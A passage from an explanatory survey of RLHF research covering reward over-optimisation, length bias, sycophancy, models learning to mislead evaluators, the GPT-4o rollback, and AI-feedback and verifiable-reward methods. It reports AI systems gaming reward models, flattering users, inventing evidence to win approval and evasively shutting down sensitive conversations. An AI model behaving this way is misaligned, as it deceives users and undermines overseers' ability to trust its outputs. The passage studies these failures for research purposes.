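The gold model is consistent, whereas human annotators get tired and disagree with each other. It also has the same architecture as the proxies, so they may all miss the same flaws that a person would notice.

One of the study's examples uses the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10, the proxy's top-ranked answer was "A sponge", which the gold model scored at 0.48. With n = 100, it was a description of a tornado, which scored −0.34. With n = 30,000, it was a sentence about potholes damaging vehicles, which scored 0.55, higher than the correct answer. This is a single question, and the curves are much smoother when averaged over many, but it shows that a high gold score doesn't guarantee that a person would be satisfied.

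The set-up also treats the gold labels as correct by definition, so it can't measure the harm done when annotators choose the wrong answer. Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, and they cautioned against extrapolating their formulas to systems that could.

### Over-optimisation without a separate reward model

DPO has no separate reward model for the policy to exploit, but it also suffers from over-optimisation. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, 2024) trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on the Reddit summaries. They used DPO, IPO and SLiC, each at seven settings of β, and used GPT-4 to compare the models' summaries with those in the dataset.

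With all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as the policy moved away from the reference model. Policies allowed to move far from the reference model usually did best after only a quarter of the data, then got worse. The smallest model began to over-optimise almost immediately. IPO was the least affected, and the largest model trained with it showed little or no decline.

Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, but so did a simple quadratic curve in d. The data therefore support the claim that win rates rise and then fall as d increases, but they don't favour that formula over the quadratic. GPT-4 was the only judge in these comparisons, and the largest model was small by current standards.

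The researchers illustrate the problem with three possible answers, A, B and C, and a dataset of two comparisons, one preferring A to B and the other B to A. The loss is lowest when A and B are equally favoured relative to the reference model, and it doesn't depend on C. A policy that splits its answers evenly between A and B therefore has the same loss as one that almost always answers C, which appears in neither comparison.

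DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answers. Win rates at first improved as this probability fell and declined only after it had fallen further, so the fall was not a reliable warning sign of over-optimisation.

### Longer answers

Length is the best-studied example of a feature that policies exploit. Stiennon and colleagues asked annotators to improve summaries with small edits. When an edit made the summary shorter, other people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, but the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time.

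Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, measured how much of PPO's reward gain came from longer answers. They trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three datasets: WebGPT, which has human judgements of answers to general questions; Stack, which uses votes on technical answers; and RLCD, whose preferences are synthetic. They grouped answers into 20-token ranges of length and compared rewards before and after PPO within each range. Any gain within a range couldn't be due to longer answers.

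They also replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target length − 1 |

The win rates in the table are against the supervised fine-tuned model, according to a set of simulated judges.

| Dataset | Average tokens before and after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length | Win rate, normal PPO | Win rate, length-only PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
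| WebGPT | 100 → 230 | 2% | 58% | 56% |
| Stack | 203 → 257 | 53% | 58% | 59% |
| RLCD | 59 → 94 | 27% | 63% | 64% |

A reward based only on length did about as well as one learned from preferences. Any bias the simulated judges may have towards longer answers can't fully explain this. On WebGPT, length-only PPO produced answers averaging 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight answers from the original model gave an average of 141 tokens, but won only 48% of the time. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty discouraged padding and repetition, so the policy had to reach the target length with more descriptive text.

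The datasets favoured length only slightly. In WebGPT, the longer answer won 56% of comparisons, but the reward model's scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length. The reward models had low confidence on most comparisons, and the ones they predicted most easily tended to be those that the longer answer won. They seem to have learned a weak tendency in the data as a strong rule. The bias is hard to remove partly because longer answers can be better when they contain more information.

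### How well do the remedies work?

Singhal and colleagues tried to correct for length at several points in training. Changes to PPO, such as a stronger KL penalty or a deduction for long answers, usually made answers shorter than standard PPO did, but the answers were still longer than before training. None of these changes raised the win rate, and the deduction for length stopped the policy from learning properly on two of the three datasets.

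Balancing the comparisons, so that longer and shorter answers won equally often, worked well on Stack, where answers became shorter than the original model's and beat normal PPO's 57% of the time. On RLCD, the same treatment won only 44% of the time against normal PPO, and on WebGPT it left the reward model barely better than guessing. For DPO, Rafailov and colleagues found that a length correction changed the relationship between quality and KL divergence but didn't prevent over-optimisation, and might make it worse. Policies evidently exploit other features when length is corrected for.

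A larger reward model can reduce over-optimisation. In *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), a policy trained against a 7-billion-parameter reward model raised its reward by writing longer answers, while the answer length of one trained against a 72-billion-parameter model stayed much more stable. The larger model also gave about 3% higher accuracy on a mathematics competition, but made almost no difference to performance on code.

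With an ensemble of reward models, developers can average the scores, as Christiano and colleagues did, or use the lowest, so that an answer has to satisfy every model. An ensemble guards against errors that only one model makes, but if all the models have learned to favour long answers, a long answer will still score well. In the titles of their 2023 papers, Coste and colleagues say that ensembles "help mitigate overoptimization", and Eisenstein and colleagues say that they "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking".

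Fresh labels deal with the cause more directly, and Christiano and colleagues' Pong policy went wrong without them. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If developers split the total distance d into k equal rounds and train a new reward model for each, the final gold score becomes

d × (α − β × log d + β × log k)

The gain over a single round is β × d × log k. This result is calculated rather than measured, and it assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. If the formula held exactly, four rounds would let the policy go four times as far before its quality peaked, and the peak would be four times as high. Adding rounds can't keep increasing the gain indefinitely, and the researchers expect the formula to break down when the rounds become too short. New labels also wouldn't reduce the random error that lowers α.

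Early stopping is the easiest remedy, but developers can't tell from the reward when to stop. *R-Align* (2026) describes two training runs that started from the same 8-billion-parameter model and used different reward models. The reward rose steadily in both. One policy kept improving, while the other's average score on tests of general ability, science, code and instruction-following collapsed. With DPO and SLiC, Rafailov and colleagues found little or no relationship between a policy's quality and its accuracy at ranking the comparisons. Developers therefore need a separate check during training, from people or from a judge whose scores aren't used to train the policy.

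### Does an accurate reward model produce a better policy?

The two reward models in *R-Align* had similar scores on standard benchmarks, which mostly measure how often a reward model picks the better answer from a fixed set. Researchers had doubted such scores for some time. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) found that, among the best reward models, higher scores on RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, correlated with worse results after RLHF.

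*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder test with 1,865 prompts, most of them new questions from real users. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one good answer among four, so guessing scores 25%. The prompts cover factual accuracy, mathematics, safety, staying on topic and following precise instructions. Others, such as a request to name a colour of the rainbow, have many correct answers and test whether the reward model strongly favours one of them. Leading models scored about 20 points lower than on the original benchmark.

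The researchers then tested whether these benchmark scores predicted the quality of the answers chosen in best-of-16 sampling. Across 113 reward models, the correlation was 0.87.

The benchmark only roughly predicted how well a reward model would work for PPO. Malik and colleagues trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with 17 reward models. Those with low benchmark scores tended to produce poor policies, but those scoring anywhere from 49.8 to 68.5 produced similarly good ones. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which came from a different line of models than the policy, hardly improved it at all. Results also suffered when the reward model had trained on different kinds of prompts than the policy. The researchers recommend copying the recipe of a successful reward model and applying it to one's own model instead of downloading the top-ranked one.

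The contrast between the two uses makes sense given Gao and colleagues' results. Best-of-16 keeps the divergence at 1.84 or below, so the reward model selects from answers that the original policy already writes. PPO can move the policy much further, until it writes answers that no fixed benchmark contains.

Accuracy also counts every mistake equally. Misjudging two answers that the policy would never write may do no harm, while overrating a common kind of bad answer can ruin training. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes measures that give more weight to harmful mistakes. These usually predicted the trained model's performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was still weak in some experiments.

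## What do models learn when annotators misjudge answers?

In one of OpenAI's early experiments with human comparisons, a simulated robot hand was trained to grasp an object. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) reports that the hand instead learned to place itself between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to have a grip. This required no awareness of the evaluators. People preferred clips that looked like a grasp, and training raised the reward for whatever looked that way on screen.

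This differs from over-optimisation, where people can usually see that the answers the reward model overrates are bad. The hand's reward model could predict people's choices perfectly and still reward the wrong behaviour, because the people were mistaken.

Fresh comparisons help with over-optimisation, but they can't correct a mistake that annotators keep making. If 70% of annotators prefer the fake grasp to a clumsy real one, the Bradley-Terry model gives the fake a score 0.85 higher. A million more comparisons from the same camera angle would only confirm that figure. OpenAI fixed the problem by adding thick white lines to the picture to help people judge depth. Text rarely has such a simple fix, since spotting a false statement may require looking it up or knowing the subject.

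### Confident wording

Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023), in *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, tested whether the tone of an answer affects how many errors people find in it. They had language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound either authoritative and persuasive or cautious and uncertain, and other versions varied in complexity of language. Crowd workers then marked the errors in each output. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

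The crowd workers missed many factual errors, and they missed more when the answer sounded assertive. They thought cautious answers contained more factual errors than answers written with no instruction about tone, but the researchers found fewer errors in the cautious ones. The cautious answers tended to be shorter, so they made fewer claims that could be wrong.

The researchers acknowledge that their own checks are not unbiased, since they knew what they were testing for. But their finding fits another part of the study, in which one group of crowd workers marked errors and a separate group rated overall quality from 1 to 5. Refusals to answer lowered the quality rating most. Factual errors lowered it much less, probably because finding them takes effort, while a refusal is obvious.

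Crowd workers also let a general impression affect specific judgements. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed them an answer to a completely different prompt. The workers correctly marked it as irrelevant, but they also marked it down for factual accuracy, which doesn't depend on the prompt. Annotators' ratings of truth and style may therefore not be independent, even when they are asked about each separately.

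Assertiveness and quality ratings correlated at 0.68. This doesn't show which causes the other, since better answers may sound more confident. Llama 2 13B Chat, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than the other models at the same quality rating. Hosking and colleagues call this preliminary evidence that RLHF makes models more assertive, but it is weak because the models differed in many other ways.

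### Agreeing with the user

Annotators may also prefer an answer because it agrees with them. Researchers call a model sycophantic when it seeks approval in unwanted ways, usually by endorsing what the user believes even if it is false. Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested five assistants from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta in four ways:

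- They asked for feedback on arguments, poems and solutions to mathematics problems. The assistants were more positive when the user claimed to like or to have written the text, and more negative when the user claimed to dislike it.
- They challenged answers by saying "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" GPT-4 correctly named China as the largest producer of rice in 2020, then apologised and switched to India. Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.
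- They added a tentative opinion to a question, such as "I think the answer is X, but I'm really not sure". A wrong suggestion lowered accuracy by up to 27%, with the largest drop for Llama 2. GPT-4 was the least affected.
- They asked for an analysis of a famous poem but named the wrong poet. The assistants often repeated the mistake, although they could identify the real author when asked. One discussed John Donne's "Song" as a poem by Sylvia Plath.

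A model should sometimes change its answer when a user objects, since the user may know better. But the user in the second test gave no reason for objecting, and the assistants changed even answers they had rated as highly confident.

Sharma and colleagues examined 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data to find out whether human judgements encourage this behaviour. GPT-4 compared the two replies in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. The researchers fitted a statistical model to predict the annotator's choice from these features. It was right 71.3% of the time on new comparisons, about as often as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

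Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of which reply annotators preferred. They were also more likely to prefer truthful replies. No single feature changed a reply's chance of being preferred by more than about six percentage points, so their preference for agreement was mild.

The researchers also compared well-written answers that confirmed a user's false belief with answers that corrected it. People and reward models both tended to choose the correction, but the paper reports that they chose the false answer "a non-negligible fraction of the time".

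Optimising against the reward model used for Claude 2 increased some kinds of sycophancy and decreased others. The researchers then made a second version of the reward model by giving it a dialogue in which the user explicitly asked for truthful answers. Choosing the best of several answers with this version gave more truthful results than choosing with the original. The original reward model could therefore identify more truthful answers, but didn't always score them highest.

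### When training amplifies a small bias

A six-point preference may seem too small to matter, but training can turn it into a much larger change in behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens. They start from the same formula for the best policy as the derivation of DPO. Suppose a prompt contains a false belief, and the reference model endorses it with probability p. Training then changes that probability by

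p × (1 − p) × (M_agree − M_correct) / Z

where M_agree is the average of exp(reward/β) over answers that endorse the belief, M_correct is the same average over answers that don't, and Z is the total from that formula. Sycophancy increases on that prompt if M_agree is larger than M_correct.

The next table applies this to a reference model whose answers agree with the false belief 20% of the time. The calculation assumes that all agreeing answers have one score and all corrections have another, and it uses the Bradley-Terry model to derive the gap between the two scores from annotators' choices.

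| Annotators preferring the agreeing answer | Agreement after training, β = 1 | Agreement after training, β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 44% | 16% | 2% |
| 50% | 20% | 20% |
| 56% | 24% | 74% |
| 70% | 37% | 99.9% |

If annotators prefer the answer that agrees with the user 56% of the time, the effect is small when the KL penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, the same preference turns a model that usually corrects the user into one that usually agrees. These results are for the theoretical optimum policies, which real training doesn't reach, but they show why slightly biased annotators can produce a very biased model.

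Shapira and colleagues point out that the effect nearly disappears when the reference model is confident of the facts, because p × (1 − p) is then close to zero. This protection weakens as β falls. If the reference model endorses the belief 1% of the time and 70% of annotators prefer agreement, training raises that rate to 2.3% when β is 1 and to 98% when β is 0.1.

When scores vary among agreeing answers and among corrections, the difference between the two groups' average scores determines whether sycophancy rises or falls only if the penalty is strong. With a weaker penalty, a few agreeing answers with exceptionally high scores can outweigh the rest, so sycophancy may increase even though corrections score better on average.

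Covering both sides of an issue in the training data doesn't remove the bias either. Annotators may reward agreement both with a user who thinks a tax is too high and with one who thinks it is too low. The reward model then learns to score agreement highly, whatever the opinion.

The researchers measured the gap in public reward models using questions in which the user suggests or defends a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 answers that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it. The endorsements scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several answers made sycophancy more common on those questions and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

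Annotators may reward agreement because they find it kinder or more supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. If they often share it, the bias toward agreement should be strongest when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers, as Bai and colleagues' annotators and Meta's did. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that using a different person for each job would produce less sycophantic models, but they haven't tested this.

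Comparisons may not be the only source of the problem. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (Yao, Parihar and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 open models from five families at successive stages of training. Base models rarely dropped an answer because the user objected, but every model with later training did. When the objection named an alternative answer, most of these models gave up firmly held answers as often as loosely held ones. The later stages include supervised fine-tuning, so demonstrations may teach some of this behaviour before any comparisons are used. The study also found a second kind of sycophancy with a different origin, which fits earlier reports of sycophancy in base models.

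### Learning to convince people of wrong answers

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes wrong answers harder for people to detect. They used two tasks with known correct answers so they could check whether the answers people approved were right.

In the first task, a model answered a question about a passage of around 5,000 tokens by choosing one of two options and arguing for it. Evaluators could read the passage and had three minutes to decide which option was correct. In the second task, a model wrote a program to solve a contest problem. Evaluators had ten minutes, and could write test cases and run the program on them. The 35 evaluators for the reading task were native English speakers, mostly teachers, writers, editors or college students. The ten evaluators for the programming task were students with Python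 experience. All the evaluators earned more for correct judgements.

The researchers used PPO to train a 7-billion-parameter model for each task. On the reading task they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of arguments about such passages, and the other on general preferences from Chatbot Arena. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests for its problem. They chose this rule because evaluators in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program, all of them simple.

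People approved of the models' outputs more often after training, but the models were hardly any more accurate. The false acceptance rate in the table is the share of wrong outputs that people judged correct, measured on questions that the model got wrong both before and after RLHF.

| Setting | Rise in approval | Evaluators' error rate | False acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
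| Reading, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

After RLHF, evaluators in the first setting did worse than chance. They put in at least as much effort as before. On the reading task they used the full three minutes both before and after RLHF, and on programming they spent slightly longer on the trained model's outputs (558 seconds instead of 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Between 71% and 90% of evaluators, depending on the setting, made more mistakes after the model was trained, so the result wasn't caused by a few gullible people.

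The reading model invented evidence both before and after RLHF. Before RLHF, this evidence was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the model sometimes switched sides halfway through an argument. Its arguments were more consistent after RLHF. In one case, the model supported a wrong answer about academic publishing with made-up economic statistics, and an evaluator cited those statistics as a reason to agree.

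The programming model's code became harder to read, with more complicated logic and fewer separate functions. Evaluators who couldn't follow the code had to rely on their own tests, and the wrong programs often passed them all. One such program passed only 26.8% of the benchmark's full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the first test an evaluator wrote.

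Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward based only on whether the answer was correct. Accuracy improved, and false acceptance increased much less than with the flawed rewards, so PPO itself was not the main problem.

### Does this resemble ordinary training?

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026), in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, found serious problems in the code for the reading task. The code cut the passages so short that about 86% to 88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question, so the policy usually couldn't work out the right answer. The reward models saw the question, the two options and the argument, but none of the passage, so they couldn't check the answer and could reward little except a persuasive argument.

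When the critics reran the original code, the trained model chose the same letter for about 98% of its answers. They then repeated the experiment with the general reward model, giving both models the full passage. They also switched from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, which can process much longer texts, and had the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, whereas in the original set-up it had fallen from about 52% to 50%.

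Most of the gain came from restoring the missing text while keeping the other changes. With the shortened passages, the newer model learned little, though its accuracy no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen and colleagues told the critics that they had deliberately limited the reward model's information, because human judges often can't check everything either. However, they don't mention this in their paper, and they present the set-up as ordinary RLHF. Developers would normally treat it as a bug if a reward model scored answers about a document without having the document as input.

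The rerun doesn't settle the question either. The critics had a tight computing budget, repeated only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human study. A model that is right 72% of the time could still have become more convincing when it is wrong. On programming, they found a milder problem. The code cut off about a third of the prompts and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged dense, unreadable code.

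I think the original study is good evidence that a model trained on a reward that can't detect errors can mislead people, but poor evidence of how often normal RLHF has this effect. Production reward models usually receive the whole prompt, but annotators often can't check every claim in a long or technical answer, so they reward plausibility in much the same way.

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimising for human approval gives models an incentive to mislead. They say this has already happened in production, but with ratings from users rather than paid annotators. Annotators follow instructions about what counts as a good answer, while users can rate an answer highly because it pleased them.

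### User ratings and GPT-4o

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI saw that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about 24 hours.

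OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and had not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A longer account, OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), followed on 2 May and explained more of the training. OpenAI normally combines several reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. The update added one based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons.

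A thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, so these ratings are often useful. But users can also favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that a new reward signal based on these ratings, combined with other changes, weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The other changes included better use of fresh data and of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

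OpenAI calls this an early assessment, and neither account includes an experiment that removes only the user ratings. The ratings are a plausible cause, but we don't know how much of the change they explain.

OpenAI's tests before release had mostly looked good, and the small number of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release checks did not include a test for sycophancy, and the company launched the update based on the users' response. It later called this the wrong decision. OpenAI had trained the updated model partly on users' approval, so a trial that measured their approval was unlikely to reveal the sycophancy.

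OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to let behavioural problems block a launch even when the metrics look good. It also said it would give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That might discourage flattery that people tire of, but people can stay satisfied with bad advice for a long time.

### Can annotators judge better?

Expertise and care probably help. Hosking and colleagues found errors that crowd workers missed, but they had written the study themselves. OpenAI's expert testers sensed a change that its user trial did not reveal, but only vaguely. Neither case shows how much better a model would be if experts supplied its training data. Wen and colleagues' evaluators had relevant experience and still accepted many wrong answers, though Wen's team did not compare them with more or less capable people.

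More time should help too. The correct answers for the reading task came from groups of three to five people with no time limit, so careful readers could evidently answer questions that many evaluators got wrong in three minutes. Wen and colleagues did not test longer limits, so their results don't show how much extra time would have reduced the false acceptance rate. Extra time also costs money, since annotators who spend an hour on each comparison will complete far fewer of them.

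A tool helps annotators most when it exposes the errors they are missing, as the white lines did for the robot hand. Running code is a powerful check, but Wen and colleagues' evaluators mostly tried simple inputs, and training had rewarded programs for passing simple tests. Harder tests would have caught more errors. Researchers have also tried giving annotators critiques written by a model.

Developers can instead change the training data or the reward. Hosking and colleagues suggest precise instructions, several worked examples and a trained group of annotators, but they expect this to solve only part of the problem. Others have trained models on synthetic examples to reduce sycophancy. Shapira and colleagues propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer endorses a false belief. In the example where 70% of annotators prefer agreement, a penalty of 0.85 would cancel the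 reward advantage of agreeing and keep the rate of agreement at its starting level.

They proved that, for a given β, this correction changes the trained policy as little as possible while preventing an increase in sycophancy. They didn't train a model with it, but cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman in which a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model picked the best of several answers. The method needs a reliable way to detect agreement during training. People often imply a belief without stating it, and a policy may learn to agree in ways the detector misses.

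One correction may not work for every kind of sycophancy. *Gotta Catch them all* (Jain, Yost and Abdullah, 2026) studied three proposed kinds across 948 situations involving social pressure. The answers were so alike that a classifier given only the text identified the kind just 57.8% of the time, but the model's internal activity separated the three kinds perfectly from the fourteenth layer onwards.

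It is hard to say how much assistants have improved since Sharma and colleagues tested them in 2023. OpenAI's two accounts contain no measurements of sycophancy before and after the rollback. Yao and colleagues' results from October 2026 show that open models still abandon correct answers under pressure, but they don't cover the latest commercial assistants. Studies also measure sycophancy differently. In *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models*, Batzner, Stocker and colleagues (2025) identified five main methods and found that research did not examine whether people perceive the answers as sycophantic. A model could therefore do better on one of these tests without its users noticing less flattery.

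## How much human annotation does training still need?

OpenAI's annotators ranked answers to about 33,000 prompts for InstructGPT, and Meta bought more than 1.4 million comparisons for Llama 2. Developers have since tried to use fewer human judgements. Some chose their examples more carefully, and others replaced human judges with language models or automatic checks, such as running a program and testing its output.

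### Are a thousand examples enough?

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's 65-billion-parameter LLaMA model on 1,000 prompts and answers, without preference comparisons or reinforcement learning. They took 750 of the examples from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and a Reddit forum for short stories, wrote 200 themselves, and adapted the other 50 from an existing collection of tasks.

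Crowd workers then compared LIMA's answers to 300 prompts with those of other assistants. They preferred LIMA's answer, or saw no significant difference, in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model trained with human feedback. They preferred GPT-4's answer to LIMA's 57% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues argue that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that later training mostly teaches it which style and format to use. They call this the superficial alignment hypothesis. As evidence, they report that adding 30 example conversations to the training data raised the share of excellent replies in live chats from 45% to 76%. In tests on a smaller model, with ChatGPT as the judge, filtering the examples for quality improved the answers, but training on up to 16 times as many examples did not.

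A small dataset can still contain a lot of human work. Each Stack Exchange answer in LIMA's training data was the top answer to its question and had a score of at least 10 from the site's voters. The researchers found writing their own examples so demanding that they doubted the approach would scale. LIMA was also less reliable than a commercial product, and it answered only 24 of 30 sensitive prompts safely.

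The main evidence against the hypothesis comes from tasks with a right answer. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's 1,000 examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The first solved 14.7% of new problems and the second 46.5%. But when GPT-4o compared their answers using LIMA's judging prompt, it preferred the first model's 84% of the time and the second's less than 1%. Training on LIMA's examples had taught the first model to sound like a good assistant, and GPT-4o favoured that style even when the answer was wrong.

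Raghavendra and colleagues also sorted the mistakes by type. Formatting errors had mostly disappeared after 100 examples, as the hypothesis predicts, but reasoning errors kept falling as the researchers added thousands more. Across mathematics, coding and other tasks, accuracy grew roughly in proportion to D^(1/b), where D is the number of examples and b is a constant for each model and task. If b were 5, ten times as many examples would multiply accuracy by about 1.6. The researchers worked at Scale AI, which sells training data, but they used public benchmarks that others can rerun.

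Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to make the dispute more precise. They asked how long a program that can use the model must be to reach a given score on a task. Nobody can compute the shortest length, so they looked for short programs that worked, which gives an upper limit. For some tasks, a 151-kilobyte program was enough for strong performance. Base models could also perform strongly, but reaching their best scores could take gigabytes of program. After further training, programs at least thousands of times shorter reached the same scores.

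Base models seem to contain much of the ability, and later training makes it far easier to use. But the measure includes only the size of the finished program, not the work of finding it. Even a tiny program may have taken a huge dataset to produce, so developers can't use these results to estimate how much human data to buy.

### Written principles in place of harm labels

Training on human comparisons taught Anthropic's first assistant to shut down sensitive conversations. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) replaced the human comparisons for harmlessness with comparisons by a language model applying 16 written principles. Under one principle, the model chooses the response that a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would be more likely to give.

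The method has two stages. In the first, the researchers gave harmful requests to a model that had been trained only on human judgements of helpfulness. When a user asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, the model recommended an app. The researchers then prompted the model to criticise and rewrite its answer, and the new version advised against hacking because it invades the neighbour's privacy. They repeated this four times for each request, picking a principle at random each time. They then fine-tuned a base model on the rewritten answers, along with ordinary helpful ones.

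In the second stage, the fine-tuned model wrote two answers to each of 182,831 harmful prompts. Another model compared the answers using a randomly chosen principle, and the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" became the label, so 70% for A was recorded as a 70% preference instead of a clear win. The researchers trained a reward model on these labels and 135,296 human comparisons about helpfulness, then used reinforcement learning as usual. People still supplied over 40% of the comparisons and had written 42,496 of the harmful prompts.

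Crowd workers judged the new assistant less harmful than one trained on human harmlessness labels, at a similar level of helpfulness. It almost never evaded a question and usually explained its objections. But this wasn't a clean test of AI labels against human ones, because the researchers had told these crowd workers to prefer an explanation to an evasive answer when both were harmless. The annotators who made the older comparisons had no such instruction and had often rewarded evasion.

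Written principles are easier to revise than human comparisons, because a developer can rewrite a principle and relabel all the data instead of collecting new comparisons. Bai and colleagues needed to do this when too much training made their assistant preachy. It told people who had asked offensive questions that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewording the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help, although the researchers judged this only by reading the answers.

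### AI feedback against human feedback

Constitutional AI is an early form of reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) tested RLAIF more directly in *RLAIF vs. RLHF*. They trained one version of Google's smallest PaLM 2 model on existing human comparisons and another on the largest PaLM 2 model's labels for the same pairs. Human evaluators judged the results. The table shows win rates against the supervised fine-tuned model, which gave harmless replies 64% of the time.

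| Test | Human feedback | AI feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, win rate | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue, win rate | 64% | 63% |
| Harmless dialogue, share of harmless replies | 76% | 88% |

The small differences on the first two tasks were not statistically significant, and evaluators who compared the two models directly liked them about equally. Both models wrote longer summaries than the fine-tuned one. Correcting for length lowered their win rates for summaries to 61% and 59% but did not change how they compared with each other. Training on both kinds of label was no better than training on human labels alone. The researchers estimated that AI labels cost less than a tenth as much as human labels.

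On helpful dialogue, a reward model trained on human labels correctly predicted 76% of new human choices, while one trained on AI labels predicted 68%. The finished assistants were nevertheless equally good, which is more evidence that a reward model's accuracy is a poor guide to how good the resulting policy will be.

For summaries, the largest PaLM 2 model agreed with the human label 78% of the time. Lee and colleagues compare this with the 73% to 77% agreement among people in the original study, but they kept only comparisons in which the annotator was highly confident. Those are presumably easier, so the figures probably overstate how well the model did relative to people.

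A model judge also has its own biases, such as favouring an answer because of its position. When Lee and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, the largest model still chose the same position 18% of the time, nearly always the first, and the smallest did so 56% of the time, favouring the second. Asking twice with the order reversed and averaging the results removes most of this effect.

Other biases are harder to remove. When GPT-4o judged answers to mathematics problems, it preferred fluent wrong ones, and swapping the order of the answers would not have prevented this. Human annotators make different mistakes, some of which cancel out, but a single model may repeat the same mistake across the whole dataset. Lee and colleagues warn that training could then amplify that mistake, and they recommend keeping carefully trained human experts as the standard in fields such as medicine and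 law.

### What an automatic check can score

Some tasks need no judge because a program can check the output. It can compare the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known answer, run code on test cases, or count whether a reply has fewer than 100 words. Researchers call a reward based on such a check a verifiable reward. Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) introduced the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" in *Tülu 3*. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 on demonstrations, applied DPO, and then used reinforcement learning that rewarded the model only when a check confirmed its answer was correct. The table covers these three stages for the largest version, which has 405 billion parameters.

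| Benchmark | After demonstrations | After DPO | After verifiable rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of all tests | 77.5 | 79.6 | 80.7 |
| MATH (competition problems) | 63.4 | 59.9 | 67.3 |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 95.7 | 97.2 | 95.9 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (preference for chat answers) | 30.4 | 49.8 | 51.4 |

DPO greatly improved the chat answers but lowered performance on competition mathematics. The checks more than made up that loss but improved chat only slightly.

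DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, relied on checks much more heavily. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes training an experimental model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning directly from a base model, with no demonstrations. The model was rewarded for a correct answer and for putting its reasoning and answer inside the right markers. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because it had found that policies exploit them in long training runs.

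It used an algorithm called group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which keeps PPO's clipping but does without the value function. The policy writes a group of answers to each question, and each answer's advantage is

advantage = (reward − average reward in the group) / standard deviation of rewards in the group

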